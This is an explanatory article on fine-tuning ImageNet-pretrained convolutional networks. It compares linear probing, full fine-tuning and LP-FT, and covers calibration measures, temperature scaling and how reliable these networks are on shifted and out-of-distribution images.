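# Fine-tuning ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks and the uncertainty that transfer learning can leave unmeasured

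## What do transfer learning, calibration and unfamiliar images mean?

Transfer learning is the reuse of a model from one task as the starting point for another. In image classification, a developer usually downloads a convolutional neural network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The developer replaces the network's last layer and trains the result on a much smaller set of images for the new task, such as identifying bird species, car models or cells on a microscope slide. The adapted network then outputs a probability for every class. It is easy to check how often its top choice is right, but much harder to check how far its probabilities can be trusted, particularly on images unlike those in the smaller set.

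### The pretrained network: backbone and head

ImageNet holds about 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. Most pretrained networks were trained on a subset of it, the training set of a recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) recounts the contest's history. The training set has 1.28 million images in 1,000 non-overlapping classes, which include many dog breeds but no tissue under a microscope.

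A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter and often 3 by 3, across an image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, with large values wherever the image matches the pattern in the weights. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to vertical edges does so anywhere in the image. Each layer applies many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting grids, so later layers can respond to combinations of edges, then textures, then parts of objects. Training determines these patterns by adjusting the weights until the network's outputs fit the labels.

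*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that is still a common starting point. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer applies 64 filters and halves the width and height of the grid. Later stages shrink the grid further and add filters, ending with a 7-by-7 grid that has 2,048 values at each position. The network then averages each of these values over the 49 positions to produce a list of 2,048 numbers, called the feature vector. A final layer converts this vector into 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet class.

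The natural place to cut is just before that final layer. The backbone is everything that turns an image x into its feature vector, written φ(x). The head is the layer that turns the feature vector into class probabilities. The ImageNet head is of no use for a new task with other classes, so the developer discards it and attaches a new one. The whole classifier is then

p(x) = softmax(W·φ(x) + b)

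where W holds one row of weights for each new class and b one constant for each. With ResNet-50 and three classes, the head has 3 × 2,048 + 3 = 6,147 numbers to learn. The scores z = W·φ(x) + b go by the name of logits, and the softmax function makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 4, 2 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (the rounding accounts for the extra hundredth).

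To adapt a network, the developer starts from a checkpoint, which is one saved set of pretrained weights, and trains it on the new dataset, called the target data. The developer can train only the head and keep the backbone frozen (linear probing), or train both together (full fine-tuning).

The head receives only the feature vector φ(x), so two images with the same vector get the same probabilities, however different they look to a person. Softmax makes the probabilities of the target classes sum to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". A bird classifier given a photograph of a teapot must still assign all its probability to bird classes.

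### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability that the network gives to its top class, the largest of the pₖ. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of success: of all the predictions with confidence 0.8, 80% should be right. In symbols, for every value c between 0 and 1,

P(prediction is right | confidence = c) = c

Nobody can check this equation directly, because in a finite test set hardly any two images share exactly the same confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that made calibration a standard concern in deep learning, used an approximation that groups predictions with similar confidence into bins. For each bin Bₘ, one computes the share of right predictions, acc(Bₘ), and the mean confidence, conf(Bₘ). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted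 by how many of the n test images fall in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

For example, a network might be tested on 1,000 images. On 800 of them its mean confidence is 0.95 and it gets 760 right, or 95%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in this bin is zero. On the other 200 its mean confidence is 0.70, but it gets only 120 right, or 60%, a gap of 0.10. Overall accuracy is 88%, and ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. That is small by the standards of the field, even though mean confidence is ten percentage points above accuracy on a fifth of the images.

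ECE also depends on how one draws the bins. If the network instead got 780 of the first 800 images right, it would be underconfident on them by 0.025 and still overconfident by 0.10 on the other 200. With two bins, ECE would be 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04. With all 1,000 images in a single bin, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 0.90 and ECE would be zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a wide bin. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports underestimates of this kind, for some datasets and models, with the customary 15 bins.

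Using more bins reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer images in each bin, so chance has a larger effect on the measured gap. If a perfectly calibrated network assigns confidence 0.7 to each of ten images in a bin, it will rarely get exactly seven right, and the measured gap will average about 0.11 through chance alone. With 1,000 images in the bin, it would average about 0.01. Since ECE adds up absolute gaps, these chance deviations never cancel, and a small test set makes a well-calibrated network look worse than it is. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) found that this inflation shrinks as the test set grows, and that it is most sensitive to sample size when the true error is low. Improving a network's calibration therefore makes its measured ECE more inflated, so a small test set distorts the measured improvement.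 This problem affects medical target data, which have only a few hundred test images.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived bounds on the bias and used them to find an optimal number of bins. In practice, Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, used 15 bins with equal numbers of images. These two choices can give different values for the same network. More recently, *V-ECE* (2026) proposes replacing the histogram with a classifier fitted to the probabilities. In most published comparisons, it is wise to treat a difference of a few thousandths in ECE as no difference unless the test set is large.

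ECE is also limited because it considers only the top class, regardless of how the bins are chosen. A skin-lesion classifier might assign 0.7 to "benign mole" and be right 70% of the time, giving it an ECE of zero, but divide the remaining 0.3 incorrectly among the other diagnoses. That ECE doesn't help a doctor who wants to know whether the chance of an aggressive cancer is 1% or 25%. Gruber and Buettner proved that a classifier can score zero on ECE and several related measures even when its full set of probabilities is far from calibrated.

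Two older measures use all the probabilities and need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the probabilities and the truth:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

where yᵢₖ is 1 if image i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks at the probability of the true class alone:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(true class of image i)

If a network assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes and the first is the true one, the image adds 0.14 to the Brier sum and 0.36 to the NLL sum. If the third class is the true one, it adds 1.34 and 2.30. An image can add at most 2 to the Brier sum, but NLL has no upper limit, so one confident mistake, with a probability near zero on the true class, can dominate the average. Both are proper scores, which means that the true probabilities give the best expected result. Both also depend on how well the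 network tells classes apart, as well as on its calibration. A network can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming more accurate while its calibration stays bad, which is why papers tend to report ECE alongside these scores.

### Temperature scaling

NLL is also the usual training loss, and Guo and colleagues traced overconfidence partly to this. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by pushing the probabilities it assigns to the correct classes closer to one. In one of their runs, they trained a 110-layer ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). During part of training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while NLL on the test images got worse.

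Their remedy was to divide all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

p(x) = softmax(z / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The logits 4, 2 and 0 gave a confidence of 0.87. With T = 2 they become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.67. Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps their order, and so does softmax, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) also proved, in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, that temperature scaling is the only linear map of the logits that never changes a prediction.

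To find T, one runs labelled images that were not used in training through the finished network and picks the temperature with the lowest NLL. The network's weights don't change. The search takes a fraction of a second because it fits only one number, and it has a unique answer if the network gets at least one of these images wrong. If the network gets them all right, as Mattei and Loureiro point out, NLL keeps falling as T goes to zero, and the procedure pushes every confidence towards 1. A network that classifies all 50 of its validation images correctly could therefore be more overconfident after calibration than before. Mattei and Loureiro's simplest safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

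In two of their experiments, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.092 to 0.019 on a dataset of 200 bird species, and from 0.043 to 0.024 on one of 196 car models. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that replaces the single temperature with a full linear map of the logits, raised ECE on the birds to 0.211. It had 40,200 parameters to fit on 2,897 validation images, and it overfitted.

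These results are good, but they assume that training, validation and test images come from the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues state. The temperature is one number for all inputs, chosen to suit the average validation image. Hekler and colleagues found that it helps less as images differ more from that average.

### Shifted images and out-of-distribution images

An in-distribution image comes from the same source as the target training images. Unfamiliar images are either shifted or out-of-distribution (OOD). Shifted images belong to the target classes but come from changed conditions, such as another scanner or hospital. OOD images belong to none of the target classes.

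A pathology benchmark in *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) has all of these in one task. The researchers cut 50-by-50-pixel crops from stained tumour slides and trained a classifier to sort them into dividing cells, lookalikes of dividing cells, and other tissue from the same slides. They started from ImageNet weights and retrained every layer. The in-distribution crops came from one tumour type and one scanner. Crops of the same tumour type from two other scanners are shifted data. Crops from other human and dog tumour types are also shifted data, because they contain dividing cells and lookalikes too, so the correct answers still exist. (Gutbrod and colleagues call this group "near-OOD" because they consider the tissue different enough to make the classifier unreliable; usage varies between papers.) Crops of cervical cells and of breast-needle samples, prepared with different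 stains for different medical purposes, are OOD.

Shifted and OOD images call for different responses. The network may still classify a shifted image correctly, in which case a warning wastes a pathologist's time. On an OOD image, every possible answer is wrong, so the only good outcome is a warning.

Images that are unfamiliar to the adapted network may still resemble images it saw in pretraining. A photograph of a beagle is OOD for a bird classifier, but the classifier's backbone was pretrained on thousands of dog photographs. For the tumour classifier, neither the familiar nor the unfamiliar crops resemble anything in ImageNet. The features probably behave differently in these two cases, so an experiment that tests only one provides little evidence about the other.

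### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A model can give two classes a confidence of 0.5 each because the crop is so blurred that experts would disagree about it too. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image or its label, and more training images would not remove it. The model can also give 0.5 to a sharp crop because it shows a stain that never occurred in the training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, the main kind that unfamiliar images raise. It comes from limited knowledge, and more training images of the relevant kind would reduce it.

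A single list of softmax probabilities cannot separate the two. Several networks can, at least in principle. The usual tool is entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is 1 bit for an even split between two classes and 0 for certainty. Suppose two networks look at the same crop and both output 0.5 and 0.5. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network alone, so the networks agree that the crop is ambiguous. Now suppose that one network outputs 1 and 0 and the other 0 and 1. The average is again 0.5 and 0.5, again with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network alone has an entropy of 0. All of the uncertainty now lies in the disagreement. In general,

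entropy of the average = average of the entropies + disagreement

with the first term on the right as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and the second as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The catch is that two networks with the same blind spot will agree, and the formula will then report no epistemic uncertainty where there is plenty.

In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and the features. In transfer learning, for example, a frozen backbone may discard the one visual detail that separates two cell types. No number of labelled crops will then help the head tell them apart, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric given the features the head receives. A different backbone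 that keeps the detail might resolve it.

### AUROC

Most researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge whether a score can flag unfamiliar images. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar images that a detector catches against the share of familiar images that it flags by mistake, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one. If three familiar images have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.5 and 0.9, the unfamiliar image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

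The simplest detector flags images on which the classifier has low confidence. On the tumour crops, Gutbrod and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.53 for the other scanners, 0.56 for the other tumour types and 0.81 for the unrelated cells. The first two are barely better than chance, which is 0.5. An AUROC of 0.81 means that when a cell from a different medical test is paired with a crop of the kind the classifier trained on, the classifier is more confident about the cell in about one pair out of five.

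Values below 0.5 also occur and are worse than useless, because the detector then ranks unfamiliar images as safer than familiar ones. In a second task of the same benchmark, a network pretrained on ImageNet learned to name the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. When it predicted "grasper", its mean confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic kidney surgery in pigs, which showed instruments it had never seen.

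Temperature scaling barely helps detect unfamiliar images, because it corrects the overall level of confidence, while detection depends on how images rank by confidence. With two classes, changing the temperature cannot change this ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. With three or more classes the ranking can change, but on the tumour crops all three AUROC values changed by less than 0.005.

### The problem

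A developer who adapts a pretrained network normally sets aside part of the target data and computes accuracy, ECE, Brier score and NLL on it. Each of these is an average over the held-out images, so kinds of image missing from that set don't affect it. Two networks can have the same scores on all four measures and behave entirely differently on slides from a new scanner. In the worked example, the 88% accuracy and ECE of 0.02 describe 1,000 images from one source. They don't indicate what the network will do if the hospital replaces its scanner or someone loads the wrong kind of slide. A larger test set from the same source would make the figures more precise, but they still wouldn't cover these cases.

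## How is a pretrained network adapted, and what does each method do to its features?

Linear probing leaves the backbone's pretrained features unchanged, while full fine-tuning changes them, sometimes raising accuracy on the target data but lowering it on shifted images. A common compromise, LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), trains the head first and then the whole network. LP-FT often has the best accuracy, but the evidence on its calibration is mixed.

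### Linear probing

For linear probing, the developer runs each training image through the frozen backbone once and stores its feature vector. With a ResNet-50 and 5,000 images, this gives a table of 5,000 rows and 2,048 columns. Fitting the head to the table is ordinary logistic regression, a search for the W and b that minimise

NLL + λ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights in the head and λ sets the penalty on large weights. This loss has no local minima to get stuck in, so every run with the same images and the same λ ends at the same classifier. The developer picks λ on validation images. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tried 45 values for each dataset, from one millionth to 100,000.

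Probing takes little compute, and it is unlikely to overfit badly because it fits only a few thousand parameters. But it can only reweight existing features.

### Full fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, the developer attaches a head with random or zero weights and then trains everything. At each step the network processes a batch of images, and the training software computes how the loss would change with each weight w and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

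w ← w − η · ∂NLL/∂w

The learning rate η sets the step size. A ResNet-50 has 23.5 million weights in its backbone, compared with 6,147 in a three-class head.

The backbone receives its corrections through the head. For one image, with y as a list that holds 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the gradient with respect to the feature vector is

∂NLL/∂φ = Wᵀ(p − y)

The features begin to change before the head is accurate. At the start of training, W is random, so the direction in which the features first move is partly random too. The error p − y is also large. If the head gives each of three classes a probability of 1/3 and the first class is correct, the error is (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33). If the head instead gave probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the error would be (−0.05, 0.03, 0.02), about 13 times smaller.

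Developers usually limit the damage with a small learning rate, and many use smaller rates for early layers than for late ones. For example, the head might get 0.01, the last stage of the backbone 0.001 and the first stage 0.0001. Early layers get smaller rates because their filters respond to edges and simple textures, which most image tasks share. Kornblith and colleagues cite an experiment in which Yosinski and others transferred AlexNet, an early convolutional network, between natural and man-made objects. Freezing the first layer did not hurt accuracy, but freezing later layers reduced it a lot.

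### Batch-normalisation statistics

ResNet-50 and most later convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the output of each filter. For a filter output x, the layer computes

y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's output, and γ and β are trainable numbers. In training mode, the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch of images and also updates a stored running average of each. In test mode it uses the stored averages.

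*Partial transfusion* (2021) explains that "trainable" and "training" are separate settings. A developer can freeze γ and β in a batch-normalization layer but leave the layer in training mode. The stored averages then drift towards the target data, so the supposedly frozen backbone produces different features at the end of linear probing than at the start.

Replacing the ImageNet statistics with the target dataset's can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a filter's output has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on ImageNet photographs, but a mean of 5 on tissue crops. With the ImageNet statistics, a typical crop gives a normalised value of 3, which is unusual input for the next layer. With the target statistics it gives 0, but *K for the Price of 1* (2018) found that this adjustment often reduced accuracy. With MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, and only the last layer trained,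 readjusting the statistics lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 38.3% on aircraft and from 51.4% to 43.6% on cars. It made almost no difference on flowers and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 57.2% on CIFAR-100. Training γ and β as well helped on all four datasets, and raised accuracy on aircraft to 65.6%.

This suggests that much of fine-tuning consists of rescaling the outputs of existing filters. *How to Fine-tune Models with Few Samples* (2022) supports this with a ten-layer ResNet pretrained on a small subset of ImageNet, in which full fine-tuning changed the batch-normalisation parameters more than the convolution filters.

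Full fine-tuning normally runs in training mode, so batch normalization's stored averages move toward the new data at a rate set by the momentum, m. Each step keeps a share m of the old average and adds a share 1 − m of the new batch's value. With m = 0.999, 61% of the ImageNet value remains in the average after 500 steps, so the network is tested with statistics quite unlike those it trained with. With m = 0.9, almost none of the old value remains after 100 steps. Kornblith and colleagues found it useful to lower the momentum for fine-tuning, using 0.9 for datasets of up to about 25,000 images.

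The alternative is to keep the original statistics for both training and testing. *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion* (2021) describes this option for medical images, and *On Fine-Tuned Deep Features for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) uses it throughout. Either way, the stored values are fixed once training ends. If a new scanner later raises the filter's mean from 5 to 6, every crop from that scanner reaches the next layer with the same offset.

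### How well ImageNet features transfer

Before 2018, most researchers assumed that a network with higher ImageNet accuracy would also be a better starting point for other tasks, but nobody had tested this systematically. Kornblith and colleagues tested this assumption with 16 convolutional networks and 12 datasets, which had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. They adapted each network to each dataset by probing and by full fine-tuning, and also trained it from scratch. In the final version of the paper, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new tasks is 0.99 for probing and 0.96 for full fine-tuning.

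The first version had found only a weak link for probing. Across 13 networks, ImageNet accuracy explained 24% of the differences in transfer accuracy (r² = 0.24), and ResNets beat networks with higher ImageNet scores. The explanation turned out to be the checkpoints. These were public ones that various developers had trained with different recipes, and Kornblith and colleagues traced the discrepancy to four choices in those recipes:

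- leaving out the scale γ in batch normalisation
- label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability somewhat below 1 for the true class
- dropout, which switches off random features during training
- an auxiliary head, a second output layer partway through the network

Together these settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they changed probing accuracy by about as much as the difference between the worst and best networks in the study. Across the 16 public checkpoints, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and probing accuracy was 0.37, which is not statistically significant. It rose to 0.99 when Kornblith and colleagues retrained all the networks with the same settings. Full fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the settings, presumably because it can repair the features. A developer who downloads a checkpoint for probing therefore can't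 judge its features by its ImageNet accuracy, and should find out how it was trained.

Full fine-tuning was more accurate than probing in 179 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset. But when Kornblith and colleagues cut the datasets down to between 47 and 800 images in total, probing did at least as well as full fine-tuning.

On two datasets pretraining itself helped little. One has 196 car models and the other 100 aircraft variants, and networks trained from scratch came close to fine-tuned ones on both. On aircraft they drew level with only 1,600 training images. A lack of car photographs can't be the reason, because ImageNet has 12,455 of them, more than the 8,144 in the car dataset's training set. But ImageNet sorts them into just ten broad classes, such as "sports car", so pretraining gave the network little reason to tell one model year from the next. The main benefit of pretraining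 here was speed. Averaged over the datasets, fine-tuned networks needed 26 passes through the data to come near their best accuracy, and networks trained from scratch needed 444. (Kaiming He and colleagues raised similar doubts about pretraining for object detection.)

Checkpoints trained on much larger collections of web images are now an alternative to ImageNet checkpoints. *DINOv3* (2025) describes the most prominent recent family, trained without labels. Its largest model is a transformer, a different kind of network, with seven billion parameters. With a linear head trained on its frozen features, it reached 95.0% on the car dataset and 88.2% on aircraft. The best results in the first version of Kornblith and colleagues' paper, with every layer trained, were 93.0% and 89.4%. So frozen features can separate car models and aircraft variants if the pretraining is broad enough.

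Convolutional networks benefit less consistently. The DINOv3 family includes versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, trained to imitate the large transformer. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues, 2026) compared a small ConvNeXt of this kind with the same network pretrained on ImageNet labels. The tasks were to locate or outline objects, mostly manufacturing defects, rather than to classify whole images. DINOv3 had no clear advantage when the backbones were frozen. After full fine-tuning, it was better on colour images, but ImageNet pretraining was better on X-rays of metal castings whether or not the backbone was frozen.

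Results on medical X-rays were different. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, fine-tuned a larger ConvNeXt on seven datasets totaling 816,183 chest X-rays. At 512 by 512 pixels, the DINOv3 checkpoint beat the ImageNet one on all six adult datasets but brought no significant benefit on the one dataset of children's X-rays. The seven-billion-parameter transformer, used as a frozen backbone, did worse than fully fine-tuned networks with fewer than 90 million parameters. *A Comparative Study of Custom CNNs, Pre-trained Models, and Transfer Learning* (2026) likewise found fine-tuning more accurate than frozen features from VGG-16, an older ImageNet network, on all its datasets.

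The near-perfect correlation that Kornblith and colleagues found may not hold for today's checkpoints either. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 checkpoints on ecology tasks, such as identifying species in camera-trap photographs, and found that ImageNet accuracy explained only 34% of the differences in their performance. All 46 were transformers, so the study doesn't show how modern convolutional networks would compare.

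### Feature distortion

All the comparisons by Kornblith and colleagues used test images from the same source as the training images. Under that condition full fine-tuning usually wins. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that it often loses on shifted images, and gave a mathematical explanation. (They call shifted data "out-of-distribution".)

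Their model replaces the backbone with a single matrix B and the head with a vector v, and predicts a number instead of a class:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The loss on training inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ is the sum of squared errors, and its gradient with respect to the backbone is

∂L/∂B = 2 Σᵢ (vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ) · v xᵢᵀ

Suppose a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, so that xᵢᵀu = 0 for all i. Multiplying the gradient by u gives zero, because each term ends in xᵢᵀu. A training step therefore does not change Bu, the feature of an input in direction u. It does change the features of the training inputs, and the head adjusts to those changes. For an input in direction u, the network then applies the updated head to an unchanged feature. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

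For example, suppose inputs have two coordinates, and the pretrained backbone B₀ = (0.6, 0.8) combines them into one feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. The true rule is y = 1.2x₁ + 1.6x₂, which is exactly twice the feature, so the pretrained feature is perfect for the task. The only training input is (1, 0), with target 1.2.

Probing has to solve v × 0.6 = 1.2, which gives v = 2. The combined weights are then (1.2, 1.6), which are the true weights. The network correctly predicts 1.6 in the direction (0, 1), even though it has had no example there.

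Full fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and changes v and B together. With very small steps (gradient flow), the changes are

dv/dt = −2(vB₁ − 1.2) · B₁
dB₁/dt = −2(vB₁ − 1.2) · v
dB₂/dt = 0

Multiplying the first line by v and the second by B₁ makes the right-hand sides equal, so v² − B₁² stays constant throughout training. It starts at 0 − 0.36 = −0.36. Training stops when vB₁ = 1.2, and the only positive solution is v ≈ 1.02 and B₁ ≈ 1.18. B₂ is still 0.8, so the combined weights are about (1.2, 0.81). At (0, 1), the network predicts 0.81, but the true value is 1.6.

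The training error is zero. Both networks would also have zero error on a held-out test with inputs along the same axis as the training input, so the test couldn't distinguish them. Stopping early wouldn't help, because the prediction at (0, 1) rises from 0 to only 0.81 during training, far short of 1.6.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks whose training examples don't span all the input dimensions. If the head starts out random or at zero and the pretrained features are good enough, the error of full fine-tuning outside the span of the training data stays above a fixed bound throughout training. As the features get closer to perfect, the error of probing approaches zero relative to that of full fine-tuning. On in-distribution data, full fine-tuning does better when the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to fit and probing can't.

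The argument holds only if the features are good. Suppose the backbone in the example were (0.28, 0.96), which points well away from the true weights. Probing would fit the training input with v = 4.29 and predict 4.11 at (0, 1). Full fine-tuning would predict 1.03, which is much closer to the true value of 1.6.

### Probing, then fine-tuning

The problem in the example arises because the head starts at zero. As v grows, B₁ grows with it and accounts for part of the fit. LP-FT avoids this by first training the head on frozen features and then training the whole network from there, usually with a smaller learning rate. In the example, probing ends at v = 2 with no error left, so both gradients are zero and the second stage leaves the true weights unchanged. With imperfect features, some error would remain, and the second stage would adjust the backbone to reduce it.

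Giving the head a higher learning rate than the backbone helps only partly. If the head's rate is ten times higher, the constant quantity becomes v²/10 − B₁², and v ends at 1.55. The prediction at (0, 1) is then 1.24, which is better than 0.81 but still short of 1.6.

The same order holds in real networks. Kumar and colleagues compared several methods on Living-17, which has 17 animal classes and tests on shifted images of different species from the same classes (for example, black bears in training and polar bears in the test). A fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 classified 77.7% of the shifted images correctly. Using a tenfold higher learning rate for the head raised this to 80.4%, and penalizing changes to the backbone's pretrained weights gave 80.0%. LP-FT reached 82.6%, about the same as probing alone at 82.2%, and had the highest in-distribution accuracy. Kumar and colleagues didn't test graded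 learning rates within the backbone, and their theory doesn't cover them.

### Accuracy on shifted images

Across ten kinds of shift, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in-distribution and 59% on shifted data, compared with 83% and 66% for linear probing. LP-FT averaged 86% and 69%. Kumar and colleagues also checked whether full fine-tuning had run for too long. They chose each method's settings and stopping point using the shifted data itself, which no developer could do in practice, and linear probing was still more accurate on that data, at 67% compared with 61%.

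Four of the ten shifts used a transformer. The other six used a ResNet-50, where accuracy on shifted data averaged 72% for probing, 67% for full fine-tuning and 74% for LP-FT. None of the six used a standard checkpoint trained on ImageNet labels. The results from Kumar and colleagues below include three kinds of pretraining. MoCo-v2 trains on ImageNet photographs without labels, by making the features of two altered copies of a photograph similar. CLIP trains on 400 million web images with captions. MoCo-TP trains on unlabelled satellite images.

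| Target data → shifted data | Pretraining | Probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10, another photo collection | MoCo-v2 | 85.1% | 82.4% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | MoCo-v2 | 82.7% | 92.3% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30, new subtypes of 30 classes | MoCo-v2 | 63.2% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Living-17, new species | MoCo-v2 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 82.6% |
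| DomainNet, sketches → photos, paintings, clip art | CLIP | 79.7% | 55.5% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images, North America → Africa and Europe | MoCo-TP | 36.6% | 32.0% | 36.8% |

Probing beats full fine-tuning by 24 points on the sketches and by 2 to 5 points on four other shifts. On CIFAR-10.1 full fine-tuning is almost 10 points ahead, as the theory predicts for a very small shift. LP-FT is the safest choice in this table because it is the best, or within the margin of error of the best, everywhere.

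CIFAR-10 also provides a real counterpart to the two-dimensional example. Kumar and colleagues picked an LP-FT network and a fully fine-tuned one that both scored 97.2% on held-out CIFAR-10 images. On STL-10, the LP-FT network scored 90.2% and the fully fine-tuned one scored 81.8%.

The evidence that distortion causes these differences is weaker than the evidence for the differences themselves. In the linear model, the features of inputs orthogonal to the training data don't move at all, but in a ResNet-50 all images pass through the same filters, so all their features move. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference was in the predicted direction but only about a tenth, and on the satellite images the shifted features moved more. Distortion in the strict sense seems unlikely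 to account for the whole loss of accuracy. The prediction about LP-FT had better support, since LP-FT moved both sets of features less than a fifteenth as far as full fine-tuning did.

Experiments supported both conditions of the theory, a large shift and good pretrained features. CIFAR-10.1 tested the first condition, because its shift is small. To test the second, Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with an older checkpoint whose ImageNet accuracy was ten percentage points lower. With that checkpoint, full fine-tuning beat probing on shifted images too, by 71% to 66%.

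"Good features" here means features that suit both the shifted images and the target data, which usually requires that pretraining covered both. It did in these experiments, because Living-17 and Entity-30 consist of ImageNet photographs and the satellite backbone was pretrained on satellite images. Kumar and colleagues expected that full fine-tuning might do better if they started the satellite task from ImageNet instead. The same concern applies to the tumour crops of the previous section, because ImageNet has nothing like them. So there is no good reason to expect linear probing to protect a pathology classifier against a new scanner.

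### Calibration

All these results are about accuracy. A method that classifies more shifted images correctly can still be overconfident about the ones it gets wrong, and Kumar and colleagues didn't measure overconfidence. The theory also doesn't address feature collapse, in which the backbone gives unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones.

The best evidence on calibration in convolutional networks comes from Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*. They used a ResNet-50 with MoCo-v2 pretraining for CIFAR-10 and Living-17, and with CLIP pretraining for the DomainNet sketches. Their measure resembles ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging and takes the root at the end, so large gaps count for more. Lower is better:

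| Dataset | Test images | Probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | in-distribution | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10 | shifted | 0.130 | 0.077 | 0.114 |
| DomainNet | in-distribution | 0.036 | 0.163 | 0.043 |
| DomainNet | shifted | 0.074 | 0.362 | 0.110 |
| Living-17 | in-distribution | 0.069 | 0.113 | 0.022 |
| Living-17 | shifted | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.126 |

LP-FT is never the best calibrated on shifted data. The most worrying case is Living-17, where LP-FT had the highest accuracy on both in-distribution and shifted images and by far the best calibration on in-distribution images, but the worst calibration on shifted ones. A developer choosing among the three networks using held-out target data would have picked LP-FT.

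Three datasets are too few to establish a general rule. Full fine-tuning's very poor calibration on DomainNet may also partly reflect a bad training run, because Trivedi and colleagues reached only 76% in-distribution accuracy, while Kumar and colleagues had reached 84.5% with the same method and kind of backbone. LP-FT also needed careful tuning. To get acceptable results on DomainNet and Living-17, Trivedi and colleagues had to freeze the batch-normalisation parameters in the second stage and use very small learning rates, between 0.0000003 and 0.00001.

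LP-FT, which trains a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole network, may inherit the probe's weaknesses. On Living-17, the features barely changed during the fine-tuning stage. On a similarity scale where 1 means the features are the same apart from rotation and overall size, LP-FT scored 0.99 and full fine-tuning scored 0.78. If the probe relies on a few simple cues that fail on images from a different distribution, fine-tuning afterward does little to correct it.

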